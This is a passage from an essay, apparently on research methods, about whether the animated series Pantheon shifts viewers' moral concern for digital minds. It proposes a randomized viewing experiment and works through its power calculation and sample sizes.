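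Imagining an upload's point of view may not be enough to change people's attitudes either. *Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and artificial entities* reports two studies in which asking people to take the perspective of a pig or an artificial entity had no overall effect on their moral attitudes. Perspective taking seemed to improve attitudes by increasing empathy, but people told to stay objective also became somewhat more favourable, perhaps for other reasons, which partly cancelled the difference.

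The experiments also used much shorter stories than a television series. A person who spends sixteen episodes with the Kim family has far more opportunity to grow attached to them than a person who spends five minutes with Clotho has to grow attached to her. Longer stories also contain more material that could shift attitudes in other directions, such as the uploads' later violence in *Pantheon*. The short experiments may therefore underestimate how much a series can move people and overestimate how predictable the direction is.

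### A direct test of Pantheon

A researcher could test whether *Pantheon* gave viewers a concern for digital minds that they would not otherwise have had. The experiment could randomly assign adults who have never seen the series to watch either its first three episodes, which include Chanda's kidnapping, his loop and his escape, or three episodes of another animated drama with no digital minds in it. A second control group could watch a story about contented uploads, to separate the effect of the exploitation from the effect of thinking about uploads at all.

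Everyone would then answer an open question about what could go wrong for a digital mind, because the series might make viewers think of forced work without changing their support for a ban. After that, they would answer the labour ban question, mixed in with questions on other subjects to make its purpose less obvious.

The researcher should ask again about six months later. People who have just watched a company enslave an engineer can probably guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and some will give it to be polite. After six months, fewer of them will connect the question to the story. The delay also matters because a shift in opinion that disappears within weeks would rarely show up in a national survey.

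The main difficulty is the number of people. Suppose that support for the ban is 48% in the control group, as in the 2023 survey, and that *Pantheon* raises it to 53%. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this rise, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.48 × 0.52 + 0.53 × 0.47) ÷ 0.05²

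The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and the last term is the square of the difference the researcher hopes to find. This gives 7.84 × 0.4987 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people in each group.

Because the difference is squared, looking for an effect half as large takes about four times as many people:

| Rise in support | People needed in each group |
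|---|---|
| 10 points (48% to 58%) | 390 |
| 5 points (48% to 53%) | 1,560 |
| 2.5 points (48% to 50.5%) | 6,270 |

With only 400 people in each group, a researcher would miss a true effect of seven points about half the time.

Five points is a reasonable target. It means shifting average opinion by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Describing Corion as sentient shifted people's general views of AIs two to three times as much. Support for a law will probably move less than agreement that AIs deserve respect, since support for bans didn't change consistently in the Corion experiments.

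In practice, the researcher would need to start with about 2,700 people in each group, not 1,560, if 18% have no opinion on the ban, as in the first AIMS wave, and 30% don't come back after six months. Some people assigned to watch *Pantheon* will also skip the episodes. The researcher must still count them in that group, because leaving them out would compare its most willing viewers with everybody in the control group. If a fifth of the group watched nothing, a five-point effect on the rest would average four points across the whole group, and the basic requirement would rise from 1,560 to about 2,450.

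A study this large would be informative even if it found no difference between the groups. With 1,560 usable answers in each group and support at 48% in both, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points. That would rule out a five-point rise in support, though *Pantheon* might still have raised it by two or three points.
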